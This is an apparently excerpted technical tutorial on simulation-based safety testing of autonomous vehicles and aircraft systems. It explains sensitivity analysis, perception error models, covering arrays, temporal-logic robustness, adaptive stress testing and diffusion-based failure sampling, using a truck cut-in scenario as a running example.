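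The tester would probably never see these figures. For $p$ factors, the method needs about $r(p + 2)$ runs, where $r$ is the number of basic samples. Ten factors and 1,000 samples require 12,000 runs, which take six and a half days on one machine at 47 seconds a run. The collision occurs in only two cut-ins out of 100,000, so most likely none of the 12,000 runs would contain it. It is better to use the margin in metres as the result and to give common and rare values equal weight. The delay alone then explains 24% of the variance, the braking 73% and their combination 3%, so the tester would keep both factors.

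Sobol indices also require independent factors, but friction and spray become dependent once the tester rules out spray on dry roads. The tester can instead treat the 17 possible pairs of friction and spray as 17 levels of a single factor. To save runs, the tester can fit a fast approximation to a limited number of simulations and compute the indices from that, as *GAS* (2022) does with polynomial models of a vehicle. However, the approximation may smooth over a narrow band of failures.

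If the analysis shows that the car's type, its sideways speed and the height of the sun barely affect the results, dropping them reduces the grid from 6,640,625 scenarios to 53,125. A thousand machines could run these in 42 minutes. However, retraining might make the perception network sensitive to low sun. A simple precaution is to choose random values for the dropped factors in each run instead of fixing them. If failures then cluster at low sun, the sun's height should be added back to the grid.

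### Splitting by place

A vehicle at a four-way junction can turn left, turn right or go straight on. Four vehicles, one at each entrance, therefore have 3⁴ = 81 combinations of routes, and a journey through ten such junctions has 81¹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li et al., 2023) assumes that a vehicle's behaviour at one junction has little influence on its behaviour at the next. The tester can then study one junction of each type, which for the four-way junction means 81 combinations. Grouping those that are rotations of one another leaves 24 groups.

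Their method puts vehicles into situations where at least one has to give way. In the published tests, four vehicles start 1 centimetre, 30 centimetres or 20 metres from the junction. They start at rest, except in some tests from 20 metres, where they start at 10 m/s. A monitor checks the runs against traffic rules. The vehicles were the LGSVL simulator's own traffic, so the results concern that simulator's control software, not a commercial driving system.

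The tests, which cover four of the groups, exposed five defects:

- Vehicles accelerated at the start without checking whether they had room to stop, so those 1 centimetre from the line ran over it.
- The software used a hidden boundary smaller than the real junction and let a second vehicle in before the first had left.
- When vehicles arrived at a stop sign together, the one that the simulator had created first went first, whoever had priority.
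- Vehicles turning right at a red light ignored traffic from the left that had a green light.
- The priority order between lanes was incomplete, so a vehicle turning left could enter in front of an oncoming one that was turning right.

Some of the reported violations reflect a flaw in the rule rather than in the driving software. If four vehicles arrive at an intersection together and each must give way to the one on its right, all four wait forever, so driving software could pass that test only by standing still.

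The results also cast doubt on the grouping. In one group, where all vehicles started from rest 20 metres away, three of the four rotations broke the rule that only one vehicle may be in the junction, and the other passed. The hidden boundary was off-centre, so the rotated scenarios were not equivalent. A tester who ran only one of the four might have picked the one that passed. Running every member of a few groups is one way to check whether grouped scenarios are equivalent.

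Splitting by place also misses effects that carry over from one place to the next. Where two slip roads are close together, the truck may still be braking for the first merging car when the second arrives. A tester can check for this by running some cut-ins in pairs to see whether any pair fails even though each cut-in passes on its own.

### Splitting the network from the control loop

Another approach separates the perception network from the software that acts on its output. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) applies this to a car with automatic emergency braking. The car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph, from up to 60 metres away. Radar measures the distance within 30 metres, and beyond that the car relies on an image classifier to detect the vehicle.

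They begin by simulating the car without images, first as if the classifier were always right and then as if it were always wrong. Let $U^+$ be the set of starting speeds and distances from which the car avoids a collision with a perfect classifier, and $U^-$ the set from which it does so with one that is always wrong. The difference is the region of uncertainty:

$$U_{rou} = U^+ \setminus U^-$$

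Here the classifier's errors can decide the outcome. Elsewhere the car is either safe without the classifier's help or crashes despite it.

Next, they study the classifier alone, on 1,000 pictures of a car on a desert road that differ only in the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. Finally, they simulate the complete system in the cases where a missed car might matter.

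At 25 mph from 40 metres away, the missed car led to a collision, with a robustness of −24.60. Robustness measures how far a run stays from violating the requirement, and negative values mean a violation. At the same speed from 45 metres, the robustness was 7.67, so the error did no harm. A second network, Inception-v3, failed to recognise a car 4.88 metres away, but this made no difference because the radar covers that distance. Someone who tested the networks alone would have counted all these errors equally.

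Suppose the truck's perception takes at most one second. When the car travels at a steady 60 km/h, the truck needs a gap of 3.1 metres if it recognises the car instantly and 8.6 metres if it takes the full second. So in the range from 5 to 60 metres, the tester needs detailed camera simulation only between 5 and 8.6 metres, which is less than 7% of the range. If the network sometimes takes longer than a second, this region is too small.

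The method also assumes that the worst case is a classifier that is always wrong. A system with memory can break this assumption, because a car that is detected in one image and missed in the next may cause tracking errors that a car that is never detected would not. The tester can check the assumption by running the full system at some points outside the region.

### Replacing perception with an error model

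A perception error model replaces the sensors and the network altogether. The simulator knows where every object really is, so a small program can take the true list of objects and add the mistakes that the real perception system would make. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, write this as

$$PEM(\mathcal{W}) = \mathcal{W} + \mathcal{E}$$

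where $\mathcal{W}$ is the true world and $\mathcal{E}$ the error. If the merging car is 8.0 metres ahead and the error is −0.4 metres, the truck's planner receives 7.6 metres. The error can also remove an object from the list or add one that does not exist. *CoPEM* (2022) splits the model into two parts, one that decides whether the system detects an object and one that gives the error in its position. Each zone around the vehicle can have its own pair, because distant objects are harder to detect and locate.

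Piazzoni and colleagues tested the Apollo driving software with such models. In one experiment, the vehicle followed a second vehicle towards a red light while the model intermittently hid the second vehicle from the software. Detecting it more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the interruptions mattered much more. In another experiment, the software kept losing track of a pedestrian crossing the road. When this happened about half the time, the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues suggest that the same may apply when another vehicle cuts in.

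A simple error model can be most misleading about timing. At a gap of 8 metres, the truck has 0.88 seconds. Suppose the camera takes nine images in that time and the network detects the car in 90% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the car in all nine is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

Real misses tend to come in runs, because the glare or spray that hides the car in one image is usually still there in the next. Piazzoni and colleagues represent this with a Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed", in which the next state depends only on the present one. If the network still misses 10% of images overall, but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of nine misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.9⁸, or 4.3%, which is about one cut-in in 23. The tester can check which model is more accurate by measuring how long runs of misses last in recorded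 drives.

*Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes learned models that predict each error from the previous one. It adds that errors also vary with the vehicle's motion and surroundings, so a Markov chain with fixed probabilities may still be too simple.

### Two studies of taxiing aircraft

Aircraft taxiing is a simpler problem than driving, and an error model can make it small enough for model checking. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is heading. They divided the distance into five classes and the angle into three, and replaced the camera and network with a table of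 probabilities:

$$\alpha(s, s_{est}) = \frac{\text{images of state } s \text{ that the network labels } s_{est}}{\text{all images of state } s}$$

The table came from 11,108 test images. The aircraft was heading straight in 7,035 of them, and TaxiNet recognised this in 4,748, so the probability of a correct estimate for that heading is 0.675. In another 2,139 of them, or 30.4%, it reported a heading to the left. Overall, it chose the right class for 62% of positions and 70% of headings. It rarely made gross errors, confusing the left side of the line with the right in only 8 of the 7,024 images taken off-centre.

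The published model is simple enough to follow by hand for two control steps. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. The controller turns it right with a probability of 26.6%, mostly because the network wrongly reports a heading to the left. The aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right, and the controller turns it right again with a probability of 3.7%, which takes the heading beyond the permitted 35 degrees. The two probabilities multiply to 0.98%, and the equivalent failure to the left adds almost nothing.

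For longer runs, a probabilistic model checker does the same calculation over all paths, and 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds. The size of the network no longer affects the time this takes. Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects images on which the network seems likely to be wrong. It accepted 82% of the images, raised the accuracy for headings to 76% and lowered the calculated probability of failure. Calculating the uncertainty of the results was much slower, and the researchers could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

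The model samples the network's error independently at each step, even though successive images from a moving aircraft look much alike. In the two-step example, the second wrong turn usually requires the network to mistake a heading to the right for one to the left, and the probability of that mistake is 10.7%. If whatever caused the first mistake raised this probability to 50%, the probability of failure would rise from 0.98% to about 4.5%. The model also assumes that the test images represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, and that those conditions do not change.

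Averaging over images also hides differences between places. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) examined a taxiing network with its camera in the loop and found it particularly unsafe near the edges of the runway, partly because the camera is on the right wing and sees the two sides differently. Whether the aircraft stayed on the runway also depended on how far along the runway it started. Păsăreanu and colleagues' table distinguishes the sides but not positions along the taxiway, so if errors cluster on one stretch, the table spreads them evenly over the whole length.

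## Choosing combinations of conditions

Even after these reductions, there may be tens of thousands of concrete scenarios for the truck's cut-in, or 9.8 million if the tester does not trust the reductions. Combinatorial testing selects a small number of them so that every combination of values of any *t* factors (two or three, for example) appears in at least one test. Such a set of tests is called a covering array of strength *t*. The method assumes that most failures require particular values of only a few factors and occur whatever values the other factors have.

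### A small array in full

If the cut-in varies in only four factors with two values each, there are 16 combinations. Five tests are enough to cover every pair of values from different factors, as in an example from NIST, the US standards institute.

| Test | Perception delay | Car's braking | Gap | Sun | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 s | 2 m/s² | 13 m | high | 1.7 m |
| 2 | 0.6 s | none | 20 m | low | 13.6 m |
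| 3 | 1.0 s | 2 m/s² | 20 m | low | 3.9 m |
| 4 | 1.0 s | none | 13 m | low | 4.4 m |
| 5 | 1.0 s | none | 20 m | high | 11.4 m |

Any two of the four factor columns contain all four possible pairs of values. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the *t*-way coverage of a set of tests $D$ as

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

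where $D^t$ is the set of *t*-way combinations that appear in the tests and $U^t$ the set of all those that are possible. The five tests contain 24 of the 24 pairs (100%), 20 of the 32 triples (62.5%) and 5 of the 16 complete combinations (31%).

All five runs pass. But the truck would hit the car if slow perception, a braking car and a 13-metre gap occurred together, and the five tests leave out that triple and 11 others. If the tester swaps 13 and 20 metres in every row, the array is equally good, and its third test ends in that collision. So a pairwise array finds some three-way failures, but only by luck. The margins are more informative than the passes, because test 1 has only 1.7 metres to spare and changing its perception delay alone produces the collision.

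### Array sizes for ten factors

The full cut-in example has ten factors with five levels each. That makes 45 pairs of factors with 25 pairs of values each, or 1,125 pairs of values in total. Each test covers 45 of them, so the tester needs at least 25 tests to cover them all. For triples, there are 120 × 125 = 15,000 combinations of values and each test covers 120, so the tester needs at least 125 tests.

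Twenty-five tests would be enough only if no pair appeared twice. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) prints an array of this kind, with nine tests for four three-valued factors. The same construction gives 25 tests for up to six five-valued factors, but with ten factors some pairs must repeat. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists the smallest arrays known at the time, along with lower bounds on the possible size.

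| Strength | Lower limit | Smallest known array | Time on one machine at 47 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 36 | 28 minutes |
| 3 | 145 | 185 | 2.4 hours |
| 4 | 725 | 1,245 | 16 hours |
| 5 | 3,625 | 8,169 | 4.4 days |
| 6 | 16,875 | 44,368 | 24 days |
| 10 (the full grid) | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 | 14.6 years |

Adding factors requires few extra tests. Three more five-level factors make the grid 125 times larger, but 40 tests still cover every pair of values. Adding levels can require many more tests, because the array must contain every pair of values of the two factors with the most levels. If the tester tests gaps at one-metre intervals, which takes 56 levels, the array needs at least 56 × 5 = 280 tests.

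Colbourn also maintained much larger tables online, which were the standard reference until they disappeared from the university's website in 2025. Archived copies list the arrays' sizes and brief hints about their construction, but not the arrays themselves. Most testers use a generator instead, such as Microsoft's PICT, which builds the array one test at a time, according to SigmaZone's *covering arrays*. Generated arrays are often somewhat larger than the best known ones.

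### The interaction rule

The case for small *t* comes from old fault reports. Kuhn and colleagues examined reports from several software projects and found that testing all pairs could have detected more than 70% of the faults, and testing all triples about 90% (recounted in Qin, Cui and colleagues, *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, 2026). A similar study found that six-way testing could have detected nearly all the faults. Testers call this pattern the interaction rule. Some of the early work concerned machines that act on the physical world. Wallace and Kuhn, for example, studied 15 years of recalls of medical devices with faulty software.

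These studies can only include faults that somebody noticed. A fault that needs eight particular values may remain in a product for years without causing a failure, so the true share of complicated faults is probably higher than reported.

The rule makes sense for conventional code, where a branch usually depends on a few conditions. It is less obvious for physics, where the effects of bad values add up. The truck's margin depends on its speed and load, the car's speed and braking, the gap and the friction. A very short gap and a very slow car cause a collision almost regardless of the other values, which makes this a two-way failure. Six moderately bad values can also cause a collision, which is then a six-way failure. Including extreme values among the levels helps a small array expose a weakness that would otherwise require a rare combination of moderate values.

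Qin and colleagues also ran their own experiment on 295,624 sets of tests for eight open-source programs, comparing various measures of each set with the number of faults it detected. The share of value combinations covered was a valid predictor of fault detection, although its usefulness also depended on other properties of the set. The programs were conventional software, so the result supports using arrays for a truck's planning code more than for its perception network.

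The advantage over random sampling is smaller than the guarantee may suggest. In the ten-factor example, 36 random tests have a 77% chance of including any particular pair, and 185 have the same chance of including any particular triple. Random tests are much worse at covering every combination. On average, 36 of them miss about 259 of the 1,125 pairs, and the tester needs more than 170 to bring the expected number missing below one.

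### Whether the rule holds for learned components

A neural network has no branch that checks for a specific combination of conditions, such as low sun and spray. It mixes all its inputs in every layer, so there is no obvious reason for its failures to involve only two or three factors. *WM-Cov* (2026) and similar proposals for testing automated driving still count pairs of conditions. *WM-Cov* justifies this by saying that driving failures often arise from the interaction of context and behaviour, which is plausible but doesn't show that two factors are enough.

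Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *TestifAI*. They applied changes such as blur, zoom and contrast to classifier inputs, each at several levels of severity, and measured the share of inputs still labelled correctly. If the changes act independently, the shares multiply. For example, a classifier that is right on 90%, 80% and 70% of inputs under three separate changes should be right on 50.4% when all three apply.

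Because changes often interact, Arif and colleagues ran the tests with one or two changes and trained a second model on the results to predict the outcomes of tests with three or four. Across four image tasks and one language task, the predictions of overall accuracy had an error of less than 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the classifier. Tests with one or two changes therefore provide much of the information about average performance. This finding is weaker than the interaction rule, because an average can be accurate to within a few per cent and still not reveal a combination that makes the truck miss one car in a thousand. Also, none of the classifiers controlled a vehicle.

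Cody and colleagues used coverage to compare test images with training images. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark it is, and which of 25 regions a second network assigned it to. They separated out the test images that had a pair of factor values not found together in any training image.

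| Rotation | Accuracy, all pairs in the training data | Accuracy, at least one pair missing |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |

This only partly answers critics who had argued that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural images, because coverage is informative only if it includes the right factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the fourth factor in early experiments, they found no correlation between coverage and error, because two of the remaining factors hardly change when a digit rotates. For the truck, the same comparison could show that the training images include low sun and worn lane markings, but never together.

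Failures of learned components may also be hard to reproduce. If a pair of conditions makes the perception network fail in only 30% of runs, a single test of that pair misses the fault 70% of the time. In the 36-test array, a pair appears only 1.4 times on average. The tester can run ten arrays in total, randomly relabeling the levels to make each new one. The 360 tests take 4.7 hours, reduce the chance of missing that fault to less than 3%, and cover many more triples.

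### Two trials on driving software

*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) combines covering arrays with search in a framework called Sim-ATAV. In its test scenario, a car is driving along a one-way road between parked vehicles when a pedestrian steps out, walks most of the way across and turns back. A neural network detects objects in the camera images, and a simple controller brakes or swerves. The scenario has 16 factors, including the colours and models of five vehicles, the colours of the pedestrian's clothes, fog and walking speed. These factors have 31 billion combinations, but an array of 47 tests covers all 2,562 pairs of values.

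The controller was so simple that collisions were easy to find, so the researchers looked for borderline runs, in which the car barely hits or barely misses something and robustness is close to zero. They gave three strategies 200 simulations each and repeated the comparison 20 times. The first was to choose every test at random. The second was to run the array, then vary the three continuous factors at random, starting from the array tests closest to the borderline. The third was the same as the second, except that the factors were varied by simulated annealing, a search that mostly keeps changes that bring it closer to its target. The third strategy came closest to the borderline on average, followed by the second.

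In one array test, the network failed to detect a white car ahead, but the controller steered around it in time. The search kept the colours and models the same, changed the continuous factors, and found a rear-end collision.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the array, because both strategies that used it also concentrated their remaining runs around promising tests. A fairer control would have started with 47 random tests and then searched around the best of them. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) extended the framework to radar and laser scanners and added requirements for individual components. For example, the perception system must classify a road user correctly within one second after the road user becomes visible to the laser scanner. The search can then look for runs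 in which a sensor error leads to a collision.

The open-source tool ComOpT uses arrays at a higher level, to choose types of scenario. *ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three kinds of weather, two road layouts (straight or a T-junction) and three manoeuvres (straight on, left turn or U-turn). A left turn on a straight road is impossible, which leaves 20 pairs of conditions to cover. A solver repeatedly picks the possible scenario that adds the most new pairs. Nine of the 15 possible scenarios are enough to cover all 20 pairs.

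The tool then searches a map for a place that fits each scenario, because random routes seldom reach unusual layouts. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) says such routes are unlikely to cover roundabouts sufficiently.

Li and colleagues tested version 6.0 of the Apollo driving software on a simulated map of San Francisco. They generated 15 types of scenario and three concrete versions of each. Of these 45 runs, 39 showed a problem, but only five involved a collision or a dangerously small distance. Many of the other problems were awkward driving, such as failing to make a simple right turn because the vehicle had not changed lanes first.

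ComOpT next added vehicles timed to meet the tested vehicle at chosen points on its path. Of the 273 runs with added vehicles, 130 (48%) were dangerous, compared with 11% before. The array provided varied scenarios, and the search around them found most of the dangerous runs. Neither percentage is a failure probability, because the tool places vehicles where a collision is likely. Li and colleagues did not run randomly chosen scenarios for comparison. The tool focuses on planning and control, so the trial provides little evidence about learned perception.

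### Where arrays fall short

A covering array needs a finite list of values, so the tester has to divide continuous factors into bins. If gaps between 5 and 60 metres are divided into five equal bins, each bin is 11 metres wide and the middle of the first is 10.5 metres, well above the 6.4 metres that the truck needs behind a steady car. An array that always uses the middle value would achieve full coverage without testing any gap shorter than 6.4 metres.

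*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a partial remedy, in which the array determines the bins and random sampling determines the values inside them. If seven of the 36 tests use the first bin, the chance that at least one has a gap below 6.4 metres is 61%. If some tests in a bin fail and others pass when everything else is the same, the bin is too wide and the tester should split it.

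Eight of the 25 pairs of friction and spray are impossible because they combine spray with a dry road. A 36-test array built without this constraint contains each of the eight at least once, so at least eight tests cannot run. Deleting those tests also deletes the other 44 pairs in each, some of which may appear in no other test. The tester therefore has to give the generator the constraints before it builds the array. Wrong constraints are hard to spot afterwards, because coverage counts only the combinations that the tester considers possible. If the tester wrongly declares a dangerous pair impossible, the tests still reach 100% coverage without it.

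An array also doesn't cover different orders of events unless the tester makes order a factor. In the image tests of Arif and colleagues, three changes with six levels each give 216 combinations, or 916 if their order matters. For the truck, it is better to use a single factor for the number of consecutive images in which the network misses the car, with nine as one of its values, than to make each image a factor with the values "detected" and "missed". With one factor per image, a pairwise array guarantees a run in which any two given images are missed, but the dangerous case may be nine misses in a row, a nine-way combination that the array might not include.

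Finally, a failure may depend on a combination of more values than the array's strength covers. With five levels per factor, a random test has a 1 in 625 chance of containing four particular values, so 50 random tests would miss a failure that needs all four 92% of the time. The 36-test pairwise array does no better, since it contains at most 36 of the 625 combinations of values for any four factors. The four-way array is certain to include the combination, but takes 1,245 tests.

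Tuncali and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe arrays as a supplement to other methods, such as random testing. An array works well as a minimum set of tests that every new version of the software must pass before the tester runs more. If 2,000 runs are available, the three-way array for the ten-factor cut-in uses only 185, which leaves 1,815 for random sampling and for searching around the tests with the smallest margins.

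## Searching for failures

The 1,815 runs left over from the three-way array will be more informative if each is chosen using the results so far. A search program scores each run by its margin from violating the requirement, then changes the disturbances to reduce that margin. For falsification, the program can stop at the first failure of any kind, but to find the most likely failure it must also account for the disturbance model.

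### Turning the requirement into a number

To score runs automatically, engineers write the requirement in a formal language, usually signal temporal logic. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a limit, such as $d > 0$, where $d$ is the gap between the truck and the car in metres. The operator □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", and a subscript gives the time interval in seconds. The requirement that the truck does not hit the car within three seconds of the cut-in is

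$$\psi_1:\ \square_{[0,3]}\,(d > 0)$$

The robustness of a formula follows from its parts:

- A basic statement has a robustness equal to the distance from its limit, here $d$.
- "Always" takes the lowest value in the interval, and "eventually" takes the highest.
- "And" takes the lower of two values, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

The table gives the gap in metres for the two original cut-ins, with a starting gap of 8 metres, a perception delay of 0.6 seconds and a truck that keeps braking.

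| Time | 0 s | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s | 2.5 s | 3 s | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car holds speed | 8.0 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Car brakes at 2 m/s² | 8.0 | 5.0 | 1.8 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −3.1 | −3.3 | −3.3 |

The true minimum gap in the top row is 1.6 metres, but it occurs between two samples. Coarse sampling can miss a brief violation in the same way. The negative gaps in the other row mean that the vehicles overlap, so the simulator must let them pass through each other. If it stops the run at contact instead, every collision scores about zero.

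The United Nations cut-in rule is harder to score because it applies only under certain conditions. Leaving out the condition on visibility, it becomes

$$\psi_2:\ \big(TTC_0 > 0.81 \ \wedge\ \square_{[0,3]}\,(b < 0.1)\big) \rightarrow \square_{[0,3]}\,(d > 0)$$

where $TTC_0$ is the time to collision at the cut-in and $b$ is the car's deceleration in m/s², with 0.1 allowed for small fluctuations. The arrow means "if the left side holds, so must the right", which is the same as "not the left side, or the right side".

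When the car holds its speed, the two conditions have robustness 0.63 and 0.1, so the left side has the lower value, 0.1. The result is 1.7, the higher of −0.1 and 1.7. When the car brakes, the left side has robustness −1.9, and the result is 1.9, the higher of 1.9 and −3.3. The crash therefore scores better than the safe run. This is formally correct, because the rule does not cover a braking car, but it would steer a search away from the crash. The calculation also compares metres with m/s². It is simpler to limit the disturbances so that the car cannot brake, and then minimise the robustness of $\psi_1$.

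### Optimising whole trajectories

Black-box optimisation treats a complete disturbance trajectory as one point in a large space and looks for the point with the lowest cost $c$, for example the lowest robustness. Simulated annealing is a typical algorithm:

1. Run the simulator with a starting trajectory $x$ and record $c(x)$.
2. Change $x$ at random to get $x'$, and run that.
3. If $x'$ causes a failure, stop. If it has a lower cost than $x$, continue from $x'$. If it has a higher cost, continue from $x'$ with probability $e^{-\beta(c(x') - c(x))}$, and otherwise go back to $x$.
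4. Repeat from step 2, gradually raising $\beta$.

Suppose the starting gap is 13 metres, perception takes 0.8 seconds and the car brakes at 1 m/s², which leaves a margin of 3.2 metres. Shortening the perception time to 0.7 seconds raises the margin to 4.0 metres. Early in the search, with $\beta = 1$, the program accepts this step in the wrong direction about 45% of the time, compared with 2% when $\beta = 5$. Such steps help it leave a local minimum, a point where every small change raises the margin although a lower margin exists elsewhere.

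The simulator only has to return a score for a given trajectory. If each run is slow, Bayesian optimisation can reduce the number of runs by fitting a statistical model to the scores so far and using it to choose the next trajectory. The main drawback, according to Corso and colleagues, is that the space of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the time horizon. Letting the car's braking level change only every five steps cuts the number of possible braking sequences from 95 trillion to 625, but the search can then no longer find failures that need quick changes.

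### Growing a tree of states

Rapidly-exploring random trees, a method from robot path planning, save time by reusing the beginnings of earlier runs. For the cut-in, the tree might store states that consist of a gap and a closing speed:

1. Pick a random target state, such as 2 metres and 6 m/s.
2. Find the nearest state in the tree. After half a second, the two runs in the table have reached 5.2 metres at 5.6 m/s and 5.0 metres at 6.6 m/s. The braking run is nearer.
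3. Try several disturbances from there and keep the one that leads closest to the target. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² for another half-second, the gap falls to 1.8 metres and the closing speed to 5.6 m/s.
4. Add the new state to the tree and repeat until one of the states is a collision.

The program must be able to read the state, and the simulator must either restart from a stored state or replay a run exactly. With replay, extending a 20-step branch means simulating those 20 steps again. The "nearest" state is also hard to define when one quantity is in metres and another in m/s. The full state also includes the memory of the truck's tracking software, so two moments with the same gap and speed can develop differently.

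Reusing partial runs helps with long scenarios, but only up to a point, because a long horizon can still require a prohibitively large tree.

### Adaptive stress testing

Ritchie Lee and others introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015 to look for the most likely failure of aircraft collision-avoidance software. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Here the actions are disturbances. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the reward as

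$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance, the closest the run came to a failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one earns the most.

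The simplified cut-in with an 8-metre gap shows why the bonus has to be large. Its most likely failure, a braking car with normal perception, has a probability of 2%, whose logarithm is −3.9. The safe run has a log-probability of almost zero and a miss distance of 1.6 metres, so it scores −1.6. Without a bonus, it would score higher than any failure. With $R_E = 100$, the braking car scores 96.1, slow perception alone 93.1, and both together 89.2, while the safe run stays at −1.6.

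Lee and colleagues received the collision-avoidance software as a compiled program. Their algorithm controls only random seeds, the black-box arrangement described earlier, with one seed per time step. This also avoids having to control the simulator's sensor, aircraft and pilot models one by one, as *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) points out. The algorithm, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps:

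1. Reset the simulator and follow the tree of seed sequences tried so far. At each branch, choose the seed with the highest average reward plus a bonus for seeds rarely tried.
2. From time to time, add a new random seed to a branch.
3. On reaching the end of the tree, finish the run with random seeds.
4. Update the averages along the path, and save the run if it has the highest total so far.

Without a limit on step 2, the program would rarely try the same seed twice, so it would learn nothing about individual seeds. In the aircraft tests, a branch visited 100 times could have about 25 seeds. The same seeds always produce the same run, so engineers can replay any failure.

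The simulator must provide a way to reset, a step that accepts a seed, the probability of each step, the miss distance and a signal when a failure occurs. The simulation work per run grows only linearly with the number of steps. Other versions train a neural network to choose each disturbance from the current state, which suits long scenarios because the network does not have to represent a whole trajectory. But training can take many runs and may fail if the settings are slightly wrong.

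### What it found in aircraft

The software under test was a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace the older system, TCAS. In the simulations, pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. A failure was a near mid-air collision, as defined by the 500-foot and 100-foot limits given earlier.

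Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near collisions in 18 of them. Plain random sampling with the same computing time found none. Most of the near collisions had several causes. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot who had been told to climb started climbing from below the other aircraft.

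Of 100 encounters between three aircraft, 25 ended in a near collision. In some of these, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the software told all three to fly at the same climb rate. This problem arises because the aircraft coordinate in pairs. The developers already knew of it and were working on it.

The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds, rewarding runs in which only one of them failed. They kept the ten highest-reward runs from each of 2,700 encounters, 27,000 in total. Only ACAS X had a near collision in 28 of these runs, and the reverse search found 39 in which only TCAS did. Large random-sampling studies also favour ACAS X, with a risk 17% to 54% lower than that of TCAS. A side-by-side comparison would suit the truck after its perception network has been retrained, because it searches directly for failures that the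 old version did not have.

The encounters began from positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then looked for the worst pilot behaviour, so the 18% and 25% do not measure the risk of flying.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Adaptive stress testing aims at a single failure, the most likely one. An engineer who wants to fix a system needs examples of all the ways in which it fails. In other words, the engineer wants samples from

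$$p^*(x) \propto \mathbb{1}\{\rho(f(x)) \le r_{fail}\}\; p(x)$$

which is the disturbance model $p(x)$ restricted to trajectories whose robustness $\rho$ is at or below the failure threshold $r_{fail}$.

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, produce such samples with a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. It learns to turn random noise into examples that resemble its training data, which here are disturbance trajectories labelled with their robustness. Because failures are too rare to supply the data at the start, the method approaches them in stages:

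1. Draw trajectories from the disturbance model, simulate them and record their robustness.
2. Set a threshold that the worst 30% or 50% of the runs fall below, and train the model on all the runs.
3. Have the model generate trajectories with robustness values between the threshold and failure.
4. Simulate these, lower the threshold so that the worst 30% or 50% of the new runs fall below it, and retrain on the runs so far that were below the previous threshold.
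5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches the failure level.

For example, if the worst 30% of the truck's ordinary cut-ins have margins below 4 metres, the next round generates runs with margins between 0 and 4 metres. The threshold might then fall to 2.5 metres.

Delecki and colleagues compared this with adaptive stress testing and with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a bell-shaped distribution, or a mixture of two, to the most dangerous runs. Each method had the same number of simulations. To check variety, they collected 1,000 failures of each system by plain sampling and counted how many had a generated failure nearby. The two largest problems were a simulated lunar lander with 400 disturbance values per run and an F-16 ground-collision avoidance system with 1,200.

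| System | Method | Generated runs that fail | True failures with a generated one nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | none |
| F-16 | Diffusion | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 42% | 34% |

Adaptive stress testing was not designed to cover all failures, which partly explains its low figures in the last column. The figures still show that a high failure rate is a poor indicator of how varied the failures are.

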